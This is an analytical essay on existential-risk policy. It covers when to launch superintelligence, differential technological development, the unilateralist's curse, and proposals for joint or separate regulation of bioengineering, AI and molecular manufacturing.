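In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, like the risk of nuclear war while nuclear weapons exist. A *step risk* occurs once, during a transition, like the risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Introducing a protective technology often means taking a step risk to reduce a state risk.

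Suppose, using invented figures, that other catastrophes have a 0.2 percent chance of happening each year and that a new technology would remove 30 percent of that risk, or 0.06 percentage points a year. If introducing the technology carries a one-off risk of 2 percent, the yearly reductions would offset it after about 33 years (2 ÷ 0.06). On these figures, the risk is worth accepting over a century but not over 20 years.

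The answer changes if waiting makes the technology safer. Each year of delay gives up 0.06 percentage points of protection, so another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the one-off risk by more than that. If safety research cuts the 2 percent risk by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 0.2 points, more than three times the protection lost. The gains shrink as the risk falls, and after 12 years further delay gives up more protection than it adds in safety. The table gives the same calculation for other rates of progress, ignoring small compounding effects.

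| Yearly cut in the one-off risk | Best time to introduce | One-off risk by then | One-off risk plus cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Now | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | After 10 years | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 10% | After 12 years | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 20% | After 9 years | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 50% | After 5 years | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The longest wait in the table is for safety research that moves at a middling speed, because very slow research makes too little progress to justify a delay and very fast research is soon finished.

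Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, works out a general rule for a superintelligent system that would end all other threats to humanity if it worked. Humanity has to survive until the launch, and then the launch has to succeed. Waiting lowers the chance of the first and raises the chance of the second, so the best moment is when the chance of success is growing, in relative terms, by exactly the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that background risk is λ and the launch risk shrinks at a steady rate r, humanity should launch once the launch risk has fallen to

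λ / (λ + r).

If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, the formula gives about 1 percent. Binder notes that the same reasoning applies to a biological advance that would make pandemics more likely for a few years but permanently rarer after that.

The model implies that governments and companies, which mostly care about their own survival, may accept more risk than is good for humanity. Under its formula, a government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would accept a launch risk of about 9 percent. Binder therefore warns that publishing a safety technique could backfire. If the technique cut the risk from 15 percent to 8, that government would launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

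In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) estimates how delaying superintelligence would change existential risk. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research removes one percentage point. For the state risks he uses figures from Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk per century at one in 1,000 for nuclear war, one in 1,000 for climate change and one in 10,000 for all natural causes together. On those figures, a year's delay adds about 0.003 percentage points of other risk and removes one percentage point of AI risk, about 300 times as much. McAleese says humanity could safely wait 1,000 years if state risks were the only other danger.

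That conclusion would hold even if his guess about safety research were badly wrong, but it depends on counting only existential catastrophes. Baum cites an estimate that nuclear war has a 0.1 to 1 percent chance of happening each year, at least 100 times Ord's figure. The estimates are compatible because most nuclear wars would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild. Anyone who wants to prevent every disaster that kills tens of millions of people therefore has a much stronger reason to hurry than someone who cares only about extinction.

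### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The disease stands for ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution everyone now alive will die too.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average to 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy whenever

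(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97 percent risk. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and his later models allow for this reluctance and for safety research that continues during a delay. In most of these models, the best delay is no more than a few years. By the formula in his basic timing model, if safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to about 19 percent.

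Binder's formula gives 1 percent for the same rate of progress. The result differs from Bostrom's almost entirely because Binder uses the yearly chance that humanity dies out, which he sets at 0.1 percent, while Bostrom uses the yearly chance that an average living person dies, which is 2.5 percent. Much of the argument about whether to hurry is about which of these two numbers to use.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to test, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. He thinks an earlier or badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Work might move into secret military programmes. Computing power might build up during a ban and cause a sudden jump in AI capability when it ended, or the ban might never end. He is most comfortable with the leading developer using some of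 its own lead to pause, though he doubts that any developer is more than a few months ahead.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He also doubts that ordinary people want a thousand more years of life badly enough to accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He thinks they should be asked, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

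Bostrom concedes the point about future generations. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to an internet forum, he added that he had planned a second analysis of how to minimize existential risk, but that it "might never get done". Until someone does that analysis, his numbers are a poor guide to policy for anyone who cares about people not yet born. The conclusion is also less new than Haggstrom suggests, since *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, already includes the point that concern for people now alive favours speed.

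Life expectancy also doesn't distinguish a risk that everyone dies from the certainty that most people die. Bostrom says in a footnote that the 97 percent could equally stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each would therefore count as roughly break-even, though hardly anyone would call it an acceptable operation.

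Economists who study the same trade-off find that the answer depends on how much people value extra wealth when they are already comfortable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how large a risk of immediate extinction a planner should accept in return for faster growth from AI. The tolerable risk is much lower if people are strongly risk-averse, and higher if AI speeds growth more or if people are patient enough to care about distant benefits. Two people who agree completely about how AI works could therefore still disagree about whether to build it.

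### Building the protection first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. Much of the debate instead treats technology as something to speed up or slow down as a whole. Under his policy, vaccines, sensors and protective equipment should come before new germ weapons, and defences against nanotechnology should come before many countries can attack with it. He also wanted superintelligence to come early, because it could help with the other dangers.

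McAleese examines whether developing superintelligence first would reduce the other risks. Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe this century add up to about 8 percent for engineered pandemics and other new technologies, close to his 10 percent for AI. A safe superintelligence could guide humanity through the arrival of these other technologies, but hurrying to build it would leave less time to make it safe, which could cancel the benefit. McAleese prefers to slow the other dangerous technologies, so that AI can still come first without coming sooner. He admits this would take a great deal of international coordination.

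Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors developed the policy further in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology less likely to go wrong, from defensive technologies, which limit the harm it can do. Their third category is substitutes, which offer similar benefits at lower risk, such as wind and solar power in place of coal. Governments have subsidized wind and solar for years, so the policy has at least one large precedent.

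*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes building "Tool AI" instead of superintelligence. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. Tool AI would avoid that combination and stay under human control, and he expects it to deliver most of what people want from AI, including better medicine.

If Aguirre is right, the surgery comparison leaves out a possible treatment, which is to use AI tools that fall short of superintelligence. Bostrom himself says that if people could expect age-related decline to slow by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching one. No one knows whether tools could achieve that. Developers also have a commercial reason to make their tools more general and independent, which would gradually turn the tools into the systems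 Aguirre wants to prevent.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argues for *defensive accelerationism* (d/acc). He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filters against airborne disease, more secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true. He wants this protection to work without a central authority. Bostrom would rely on surveillance by a very powerful government in a vulnerable world, but Buterin fears such a government and would rather make each town and household harder to attack.

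Protective uses often cannot be separated from dangerous ones. Research on how a virus might become more contagious may help both vaccine makers and attackers, and an AI system that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them. A policy of speeding up protective work is of little use in such cases, because the same results can be used to protect or to harm.

The objection is weaker for equipment that has almost no use in an attack, such as air filters and masks. A well-fitting mask also protects against germs that nobody predicted. Sandbrink and colleagues also stress that governments can influence timing even late in a technology's spread. The policy therefore works best for physical barriers and early detection, and is least useful for basic research and general-purpose AI, where the stakes may be highest.

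### Whether faster growth is safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that speeding up technology in general may make humanity safer, even if it raises the danger for a while. Suppose civilization has to pass through a stage when it can build terrible weapons but can't yet defend against them. If the risk during this stage is 0.5 percent a year and the stage lasts 40 years (the figures are again only illustrative), the total risk is about 18 percent. If technology advances twice as fast and the stage lasts 20 years, the total is about 10 percent.

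They also expect richer societies to buy more safety. A person who already has plenty gains little from another purchase but has a good life to lose, so protection becomes a better use of money as income grows. Bostrom summarizes an earlier version, by Aschenbrenner alone, as a theory that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not rich enough to spend heavily on preventing their use. Under good policy, the yearly risk would rise and then fall as technology advanced.

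Hurrying through the dangerous stage reduces the total risk only if the risk is a state risk, meaning one that builds up the longer civilization stays in that stage. If each new invention instead carries its own one-off risk, the total is the same at any speed. If people also need time to learn how to handle each invention, moving faster increases the total. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can increase the danger when policy fails or when speed itself creates risk.

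Those exceptions may describe the real world fairly well. Safety from extinction benefits every country, including those that pay nothing for it, so each government has a reason to spend too little. The model is also about growth in general, so it doesn't follow that a government should speed up the particular technology it fears most.

### The unilateralist's curse

The argument so far depends on somebody being able to weigh the risks for humanity and then decide, but in practice many laboratories, companies and governments may each be able to act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, illustrates the result with 20 countries that all want the best for the world and could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risk is too great, but the most optimistic one decides that the benefits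 are greater and goes ahead, which settles the matter for everybody.

The risk of a mistaken release grows with the number of groups. Suppose that releasing a new organism would do more harm than good, and that each group has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. If the groups judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 10 percent with one group, 41 percent with five, and 88 percent with 20.

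The same arithmetic makes small groups frightening, but nobody in this example wants to hurt anyone, so Pinker's argument that very few people desire mass destruction is no reassurance. Cheap and powerful tools also increase the number of people who could endanger the world while trying to protect it. The real chance of a mistake is probably lower than these figures suggest, because scientists read the same journals and talk to one another, so their judgements aren't independent.

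Early in 1939, for example, Szilard asked other physicists not to publish measurements that would show whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published theirs that spring anyway. This one refusal was enough to end the secrecy, and the Americans then published their own measurements. Joliot may have cared as much about scientific credit as about the common good.

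States might avoid the curse if the danger were obvious enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, with an estimated 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Above a certain level of risk, pausing becomes the best choice even for a selfish state. However, each state has to act on its own estimate of the risk, and the state with the lowest estimate has the least reason to pause.

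Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that groups share their evidence before acting, and that a group alone in favour of acting should treat the others' refusal as a sign that it is mistaken. If discussion fails, the group should defer to a vote or to a shared institution. In the example with five groups, requiring a majority would cut the chance of a harmful release from 41 percent to less than 1 percent. Requiring unanimity would cut it further, but would also let the most pessimistic group block a vaccine that everyone else rightly thought was safe.

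## Whether the three should be regulated together

A vote or a shared institution can restrain an overconfident laboratory only if the laboratory has to obey it. Writers who want shared oversight of bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI have proposed measures ranging from codes of ethics for scientists to a world regulator that could call on military force. Their critics prefer separate rules for each technology.

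### From relinquishment to a global regulator

Joy's plan to relinquish certain kinds of knowledge treated the three technologies alike. According to a news report republished by IATP, an American farm-policy institute, Joy cited the U.S. government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. He thought checking compliance would depend on scientists adopting strict codes of ethics.

The precedent is narrower than the proal to give up knowledge, because the United States gave up a class of weapons while its microbiologists went on studying the same germs. To give up knowledge, somebody would have to know in advance which research leads to catastrophe. MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (September 2000), a reply to Joy, dismissed as arrogant the idea that human logic can anticipate such effects. That objection also counts against confident promises of safety, because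 a person who can't foresee the harm from an invention can't rule it out either.

Hughes expects any ban to fail and wants a global regulator instead. He would bring the three technologies into the existing system of arms control, environmental rules and product safety, and give international agencies the power to inspect laboratories. Countries that refused to cooperate would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Companies that profit from the technologies would pay a special tax to fund research on defences.

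Much of the monitoring would be automatic. Satellites would monitor for heat from runaway nanomachines, the World Health Organization would watch for new diseases, and the groups that fight computer viruses would watch for AI systems acting on their own. So even under a single regulator, each technology would need its own detectors and specialists to run them.

Hughes admits that governments have resisted much weaker inspections. The United States and Russia never agreed to "anytime, anywhere" visits to their nuclear sites. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, though Hughes is wrong to say it left the convention. Biological and nanotechnology laboratories can be much smaller than nuclear plants, which makes them harder to find.

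He thought AI would be harder still, because the idea of a "facility" made no sense for AI research. That was a fair judgement in 2007, but it is now only partly right. Companies train the most capable systems in enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide. But once a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, people can copy the model and run it almost anywhere.

Hughes's main objection to relinquishment is that governments would never accept it. The same objection applies to the world regulator he proposes, which could send inspectors into military laboratories and ask for force against countries that kept them out. He concedes that his plan may sound as quixotic as a voluntary ban, but says "we really have no other choice". That would be true only if there were no options between a ban and a world regulator.

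### Wilson's model treaty

Wilson outlined a treaty in 2013 that would cover all three technologies and could later be extended to others. He wants every country to join, because scientists could otherwise move to a country that hadn't joined. The physicist Richard Seed, for example, said he would take his human cloning project to Mexico or Japan if American law forbade it. Countries outside the treaty might also attract business by neglecting safety.

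He has three reasons for covering the technologies in one treaty. He expects them to overlap more and more. He wants the public to have one place to debate which risks it will accept. And he thinks officials could add a new danger to an existing treaty faster than diplomats could negotiate another.

The treaty rests on the *precautionary principle*, which holds that governments may or must act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. Many treaties include a weak form of the principle. Under the United Nations climate convention, for example, governments should not use uncertainty as an excuse for delay. World trade rules let countries restrict imports that may threaten health before the evidence is complete, but each country chooses its own level of protection. Wilson wants a binding duty to act that is roughly the same everywhere, because a catastrophe that began in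 one country would reach the others.

The duty would begin when the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk was above the acceptable level. Wilson imagines swarms of tiny robots that search for oil underground. If experts found such grounds, every country would have to restrict or ban the robots until their developers had answered the concern.

When nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, Wilson would require precautions against the worst case as long as they cost little, such as a failsafe in any superintelligent AI with some control over weapons. But nobody has shown how to build a reliable failsafe for a superintelligence at any expense, so a rule limited to cheap precautions might require nothing for superintelligence, the case that matters most.

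A body of experts would apply these rules. Wilson models it on the United States Environmental Protection Agency and would let it issue permits, set laboratory standards, demand reports and ban some technologies. It could also punish violators who had caused no harm. Its members would include scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society from around the world.

The experts could propose changes to the treaty, and a change would bind every member if a simple majority or two-thirds of the members agreed. Wilson takes this idea from the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Under the protocol, two-thirds of the countries voting can tighten the limits on a listed chemical for everyone, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. Wilson's version would let a majority regulate a whole new technology, even in countries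 that voted against the regulation.

The few countries that lead in AI would see this danger before they signed. In *Emerging Technologies*, an earlier and more popular account of the treaty, Wilson (2012) concedes that countries would want a veto over the experts. His 2013 version lets countries overrule the experts only by a collective vote. If each country had its own veto, the experts could monitor and advise but could hardly forbid anything a powerful member wanted to do.

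Citizens could challenge a technology in court, but Wilson thinks ordinary courts are badly equipped for such cases. American judges usually ask whether expert evidence is testable and accepted by other scientists, and nobody can test a claim that an experiment might end civilization. He discusses the failed attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, whose own scientists assessed its safety. He proposes national "science courts" or an international court, with scientifically trained judges who would have to consider minority opinions. For some activities, the developer would have to prove that the risk was acceptable.

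If a court must hear untestable claims, many of them will be bad. A court that put the burden of proof on the accelerator's builders might have blocked it, yet it has run since 2008 without causing a catastrophe. Wilson doesn't explain how judges would distinguish neglected warnings from baseless ones.

The public would take part through town-hall meetings or conferences, comment periods before major decisions, and observers at treaty negotiations. A separate office would collect public opinion and distribute safety information worldwide. Companies and governments would have to report on their work so that the office had information to distribute.

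Scientists would need safety training and would have to follow a code of conduct. Wilson compares the bodies that would enforce the code to American bar associations, which punish misconduct and require lawyers to report colleagues who break the rules. The same duties would apply whether the research was publicly or privately funded.

Under Wilson's proposal, laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would register, announce certain experiments beforehand and open their records to inspectors. The most dangerous engineered germs would be kept in laboratories with the highest level of containment. Wilson also adopts a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church to license machines that make DNA, track their location and program them not to make dangerous sequences. Each country would limit its dangerous laboratories to a number that its inspectors could supervise. Governments that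 failed to regulate these laboratories properly would pay for significant damage.

Finally, an international office would review research papers that might help someone cause a catastrophe. Scientists could still publish, but they would have to remove sensitive details. Joy had asked for something similar in 2005, when he and the inventor Ray Kurzweil objected to the release of the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. They made this appeal together even though Kurzweil was one of the best-known enthusiasts for the technologies that Joy wanted to relinquish.

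The publication rule would conflict with the public's right to information, since people can't judge a risk they know nothing about. It also fits biology better than AI. A paper can describe a dangerous virus, but the most dangerous thing an AI company could release is usually the model itself. The laboratory rules also fit biology better. The rules on registration, containment and licensed DNA machines are detailed and practical, whereas Wilson's main suggestions for AI are a firewall and a failsafe that nobody knows how to make.

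### How much precaution is too much

Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before taking cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Stefánsson (2018) observes in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that hardly any sensible rule would require complete certainty before acting. Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require precautions, or an end to the activity, whenever the consequences could be serious and the science is uncertain. Taken literally, they would rule out almost any research, because even a tiny increase in the risk of catastrophe would outweigh any benefit.

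Most defenders therefore allow some exceptions, and Stefánsson proves that two natural ones cause problems. One is to ignore small differences in risk. Suppose a regulator ignores any increase below 0.1 percentage points, and twenty laboratories apply one after another, each adding 0.05 points of risk and some useful medicine. The regulator should approve each in turn. But all twenty together add a full percentage point of risk, so under the same rule it would be better to have none of them, which makes the regulator's preferences circular.

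The other exception ignores any risk below a fixed level, say 1 percent. The regulator would then approve twenty unrelated projects separately if each had a 0.1 percent risk, but reject them as a package because their combined risk is about 2 percent. To avoid this inconsistency, the regulator would have to judge every project it will ever consider at the same time, which is impossible.

The proofs apply only to a regulator that can say which outcomes are more likely, even if it can't give exact probabilities, and a defender of the precautionary principle could reject one of Stefánsson's technical conditions. But they do show that Wilson's "acceptable" level of risk needs a definition. An international body would have to say whether the level applied to one experiment, one laboratory or the whole world's research.

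If three agencies each tolerated a 1 percent risk from their own technology, the combined risk could be almost 3 percent even though every agency followed its own rules. This problem supports joint regulation better than many of the arguments its advocates use. Somebody ought to add the risks together, but an office could do that without writing the rules for all three technologies, just as a finance ministry can add up a government's spending without running its hospitals.

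### Baum's seven reasons

In *Seven Reasons For Integrated Emerging Technologies Governance*, Baum (2013) argues that a single regime would be more efficient than several. He wrote it after a risk conference where speakers discussed mainly synthetic biology and nanotechnology, separately, and he noticed that most of their ideas applied to both. AI is therefore a useful test of whether his reasons extend to all three technologies.

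His first reason is forecasting, because every regulator needs some idea of what researchers will invent next. One good forecasting office could serve all three fields, and it might notice that progress in AI was about to speed up biology. But it would need different methods for different fields. Forecasters can measure how quickly AI systems improve and how fast the price of DNA falls, but molecular manufacturing has no working device whose progress they could track.

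Baum also expects the politics to be similar in all three fields, with campaigners worried about disasters, universities defending academic freedom, companies seeking an advantage and laboratories seeking money. A single law would let everyone have the dispute once instead of three times. But it would also unite the opposition, since drug companies, chipmakers and sunscreen manufacturers would all have a reason to oppose it. A compromise that satisfied AI companies might also be useless for controlling germs.

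The third reason is that regulators need good working relationships with industry, universities and campaigners. Baum concedes that each technology would need some relationships of its own. An official's contacts among virologists would be little help in dealing with chip designers, so this is a weak reason for merging the regulators.

Regulating any dual-use technology requires weighing its benefits against its harms. Experts could share methods for deciding when precaution is justified or how to compare a likely benefit with an unlikely disaster, but they would still need detailed knowledge of each case. A virus experiment has a fairly specific purpose, while a general-purpose AI system has a very wide range of uses, and the benefits of molecular manufacturing are as speculative as its dangers.

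Baum's fifth reason is that the risks come from research and development. Climate change results from the ordinary actions of people everywhere, whereas a new virus comes from a particular laboratory, so regulators can concentrate on relatively few people. This reasoning fits experiments that make viruses more dangerous well, but it fits AI in 2026 poorly, because much of the harm could come from customers who misuse a finished system or from the system's own actions after release. It doesn't fit nanomaterials well either, since factory workers and consumers may breathe them in long after the research is over.

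He also wants one standard of transparency for laboratories in all three fields. They have similar reasons to keep secrets, such as wanting to publish first, obtain a patent or avoid regulation. The fields could share rules that protect trade secrets during an inspection, but the inspections would have little else in common. An inspector of a biology laboratory would check ventilation and freezers, while an AI inspector would examine computer logs and test results. Nobody knows what an inspector of molecular manufacturing should look for.

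The last reason, whistleblowing, meets the test best. A researcher who sees a colleague doing something dangerous needs protection from dismissal and somebody trustworthy to tell, whether the danger is a virus, an AI system or a machine that copies itself. One law could provide both in all three fields. The office receiving the warnings would need specialists to judge them and would have to keep dangerous technical details secret, but neither requires separate laws.

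Cooperation would thus help most with forecasting, risk comparison, confidentiality and whistleblowing, which are services that several regulators could share. Baum's reasons give much less support to a single set of safety standards, the more ambitious part of his proposal.

### Whether the technologies are merging

Another argument for joint rules is that the boundaries between the technologies are disappearing. Wilson mentions a plant protein built into a nanoscale film that turns sunlight into electricity, and an advanced AI that invents new uses of nanotechnology and bioengineering. Such products could be covered by no regulator, or have to satisfy several at once.

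Medical implants already raise this problem. A wireless pacemaker is both a medical device and a computer that someone might attack. A doctor could find it safe for the patient's heart but overlook a weakness in its software. Officials who enforce export controls face a similar difficulty, because they work from lists of dangerous goods, and a product that combines several harmless-looking parts may not appear on any list.

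These examples show that regulators need to talk to one another, but not that one regulator should control every technology involved. AI is now used in farming, banking, medicine and transport, so if merging with AI were enough to bring a field into the treaty, the treaty would soon cover most of the economy.

A narrower rule can sometimes deal with the overlap. If a company checks orders for synthetic DNA, it can refuse a dangerous sequence whether a person or an AI system designed it. The people who update the checks would need advice from AI specialists about what AI can design, because a new sequence might be dangerous without matching any known danger, but the rule would still apply to the sale of DNA.

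### The case for separate rules

The practical case for regulating the three separately starts with *control points*, the scarce inputs, suppliers or steps at which somebody can check or refuse the use of a technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency can monitor nuclear programmes partly because uranium and plutonium are rare and hard to produce. Two of the three technologies have possible control points, though very different ones. Joy feared the new technologies because he thought they needed no rare materials, which turned out to be too simple.

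| | Bioengineering | Artificial intelligence | Molecular manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main actors | Universities, drug companies, state laboratories and some amateurs | A few companies for the most capable systems, many users and developers for open-weight models | A few researchers, working mostly on theory |
| Possible control point | Suppliers of synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines | Makers of advanced chips and operators of large data centres | None yet known |
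| Main weakness | Checks work only if suppliers everywhere make them | Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it | Nobody knows which input would be scarce |
| Maturity | Products in use for decades | Everyday use and rapid change | No working system |

DNA suppliers see the sequence a customer orders, so they can check both the sequence and the buyer. Chipmakers can't see what a customer will do with a chip, but the most capable AI systems need so many chips that a government can watch for large purchases. The chip supply is also unusually concentrated, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that chipmakers need to print the most advanced designs.

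A rule written for one of these control points would be useless for the other. A DNA regulator needs a list of dangerous sequences and a secure way to update it, while a chip regulator needs export licences and records of large data centres. Neither rule has an equivalent for molecular manufacturing. Officials might eventually find a rare material or an essential machine to control, but anyone drafting a treaty now would have to guess what it was.

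The fields also differ in who would be regulated. A government can negotiate with the few companies that train the largest AI systems and have their models tested before release, but it can't negotiate with every biology department in the world. Biologists already have containment levels and safety officers that AI developers are only beginning to imitate. A common standard might hold back the better-prepared field or require procedures that make no sense in the other.

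How mature a technology is affects how specific its rules can be. Regulators have decades of experience with engineered drugs and crops, so they can write detailed requirements. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule may be out of date before countries ratify it. For molecular manufacturing, the most useful obligation today may be to report a breakthrough.

Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, looked for an international body that could sponsor a joint treaty and found none that was well suited. The WHO deals with health, which leaves out much of AI, and had sponsored only one treaty, on tobacco. The United Nations Environment Programme had experience with treaties, but engineered viruses and AI systems seemed to fall outside its mandate. UNESCO discussed the ethics of new technologies but usually preferred non-binding principles.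 The OECD had only 34 members, mostly rich countries.

They prefer a new international body that would study the technologies first and draft a treaty later. They cite the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which brought governments and campaigners together and drafted the convention on trade in endangered species. Their survey of existing bodies could equally support separate treaties, since several of those bodies suit one technology well and another badly.

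Wilson and Baum also warn of "treaty fatigue". Some poorer countries lack the staff to carry out more treaties, and some richer ones dislike international law or don't want to pay for new commitments. Critics of a joint regime can use this fatigue to argue against any ambitious new treaty. But if countries have the patience for only one new treaty, a single treaty on all three technologies has an advantage over three separate ones.

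Whether a joint treaty is easier to agree on than separate ones depends on how governments bargain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has a 60 percent chance of accepting strict rules on biology, 30 percent on AI and 80 percent on nanotechnology. If it makes the three decisions independently and will sign a joint treaty only if it likes every part, the chance that it signs is about 14 percent (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8). With separate treaties, the chance that it accepts the biology rules is still 60 percent. A joint treaty would do better if the country accepted AI rules it disliked in exchange for biology rules it wanted. Diplomats make such trades, but a country that thinks AI will decide the next war is unlikely to give up its lead in AI this way.

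Making a treaty's text vague is the easiest way to win over a reluctant country. A duty that applies equally to a virus laboratory, a software company and a machine nobody has built may require little more than appropriate care. Wilson criticizes the Convention on Biological Diversity for this weakness, because it tells countries to "regulate, manage, or control" modified organisms but doesn't specify what laboratories must do to contain them. That convention covers only living things, and a treaty that also covered AI would have to be even vaguer or have a separate chapter for each technology. Separate chapters would be sensible, but they would remove much of the promised efficiency of regulating the technologies together.

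### Coordination without a single regulator

The legal scholar Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach propose a middle course in "Coordinating Technology Governance," a 2015 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They would create a "governance coordination committee" for each technology. Representatives of all the committees would meet in a council to compare experience and discuss problems that cross technologies.

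A committee would coordinate oversight, while regulators would keep their existing powers. It would collect the existing laws, voluntary codes and research, then look for gaps and contradictions. It would also bring companies, campaigners and officials together and give journalists reliable information. It would try voluntary measures first and recommend new laws only if these were impossible or insufficient.

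Marchant and Wallach developed the idea partly in response to the confusion over nanotechnology in the United States. During the 2000s, federal agencies, universities, companies and campaigners produced more than a dozen significant voluntary schemes, but no one was responsible for reconciling them. The International Council on Nanotechnology came closest to filling that role, sharing safety research and advice on handling nanomaterials. Its funding came mainly from industry members, who each paid $50,000 a year, and this made some campaigners reluctant to join. The council later shut down.

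That history shows both the need for a coordinator and the difficulty of keeping one going. The article in Issues in Science and Technology doesn't settle who would pay for the committees, choose their members or hold them accountable. It suggests a trial in AI or synthetic biology, before opinions harden as they have over genetically modified food. It also expresses hope that respected retired leaders would lend the committees credibility. Without legal power, a committee could help careful companies behave well but couldn't stop reckless ones.

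In *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, Kenneth Abbott, Marchant and Douglas Sylvester suggested a route to stronger rules. In a framework convention, countries first agree on general aims, regular meetings and ways to share scientific information. They add protocols with firmer duties later, as they learn more about the danger. The ozone treaties followed this pattern. A framework convention covering all three technologies would allow a joint forum now, with a protocol on DNA, another on AI, and perhaps none on molecular manufacturing until someone comes close to developing it.

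Governments may stop after the first step, because general aims require almost nothing of them and signing lets them claim to have dealt with the problem. GovAI's *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* nevertheless calls for standing international frameworks, because governments have usually reacted to new technologies after the fact and reach a consensus slowly. With a permanent forum, they would at least not have to create one during a crisis.

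Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, argues that control from above is not the only alternative to leaving scientists alone. In 1974, biologists voluntarily postponed some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety guidelines, which became the basis for much of the later regulation. No accident had forced them to act, and as far as anyone knows they kept to the pause.

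AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar in 2017 and adopted 23 principles. From 2020, a leading AI conference required authors to discuss the social consequences of their work. Sundaram argues that such customs shape research before regulators inspect it. But she notes that the agenda of the 1975 Asilomar meeting omitted biological warfare and gene therapy and that only one bioethicist attended, which raises the question of whether the scientists mainly wanted to avoid stricter laws.

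Self-governance is most useful against accidents, because most scientists don't want to cause one and will listen to their colleagues. It offers little protection against a rogue actor who ignores them. It also becomes harder as a field grows and more money is at stake. A few laboratories in the 1970s could agree to wait a year without losing much, but an AI company that pauses alone may lose its customers.

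Marchant (2020) concludes in *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem* that no single best solution exists and that governments should combine several imperfect ones. This is persuasive as long as the tools have different weaknesses. Several voluntary codes with no penalties would all fail to stop someone willing to ignore them. A supplier that checks DNA orders may stop that person, and a conscientious scientist may report a project that no supplier noticed.

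### Preventive policing

In the vulnerable world Bostrom describes, rules for laboratories and suppliers would be too weak, because a single failure could be fatal. He considers slowing dangerous research and changing people's motives, but doubts that either would be reliable enough alone. Governments would need *preventive policing*, the ability to detect and stop nearly anyone preparing an attack. They would also need a form of global government able to make countries cooperate.

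To show what this might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Computers would examine the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, covering everyone would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. He doesn't recommend building the system now. As Sundaram notes, he admits that it may not be desirable once people consider all its effects.

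False alerts are another practical difficulty, besides cost. Suppose 800 of the world's eight billion people are preparing an attack, and the computers identify 99 percent of them while flagging only one innocent person in 1,000. The officers would receive 792 correct alerts and about eight million false ones, so they would have to investigate about 10,000 innocent people for every plotter. Further checks could reduce the false alerts, but each check would also risk dismissing a real attacker.

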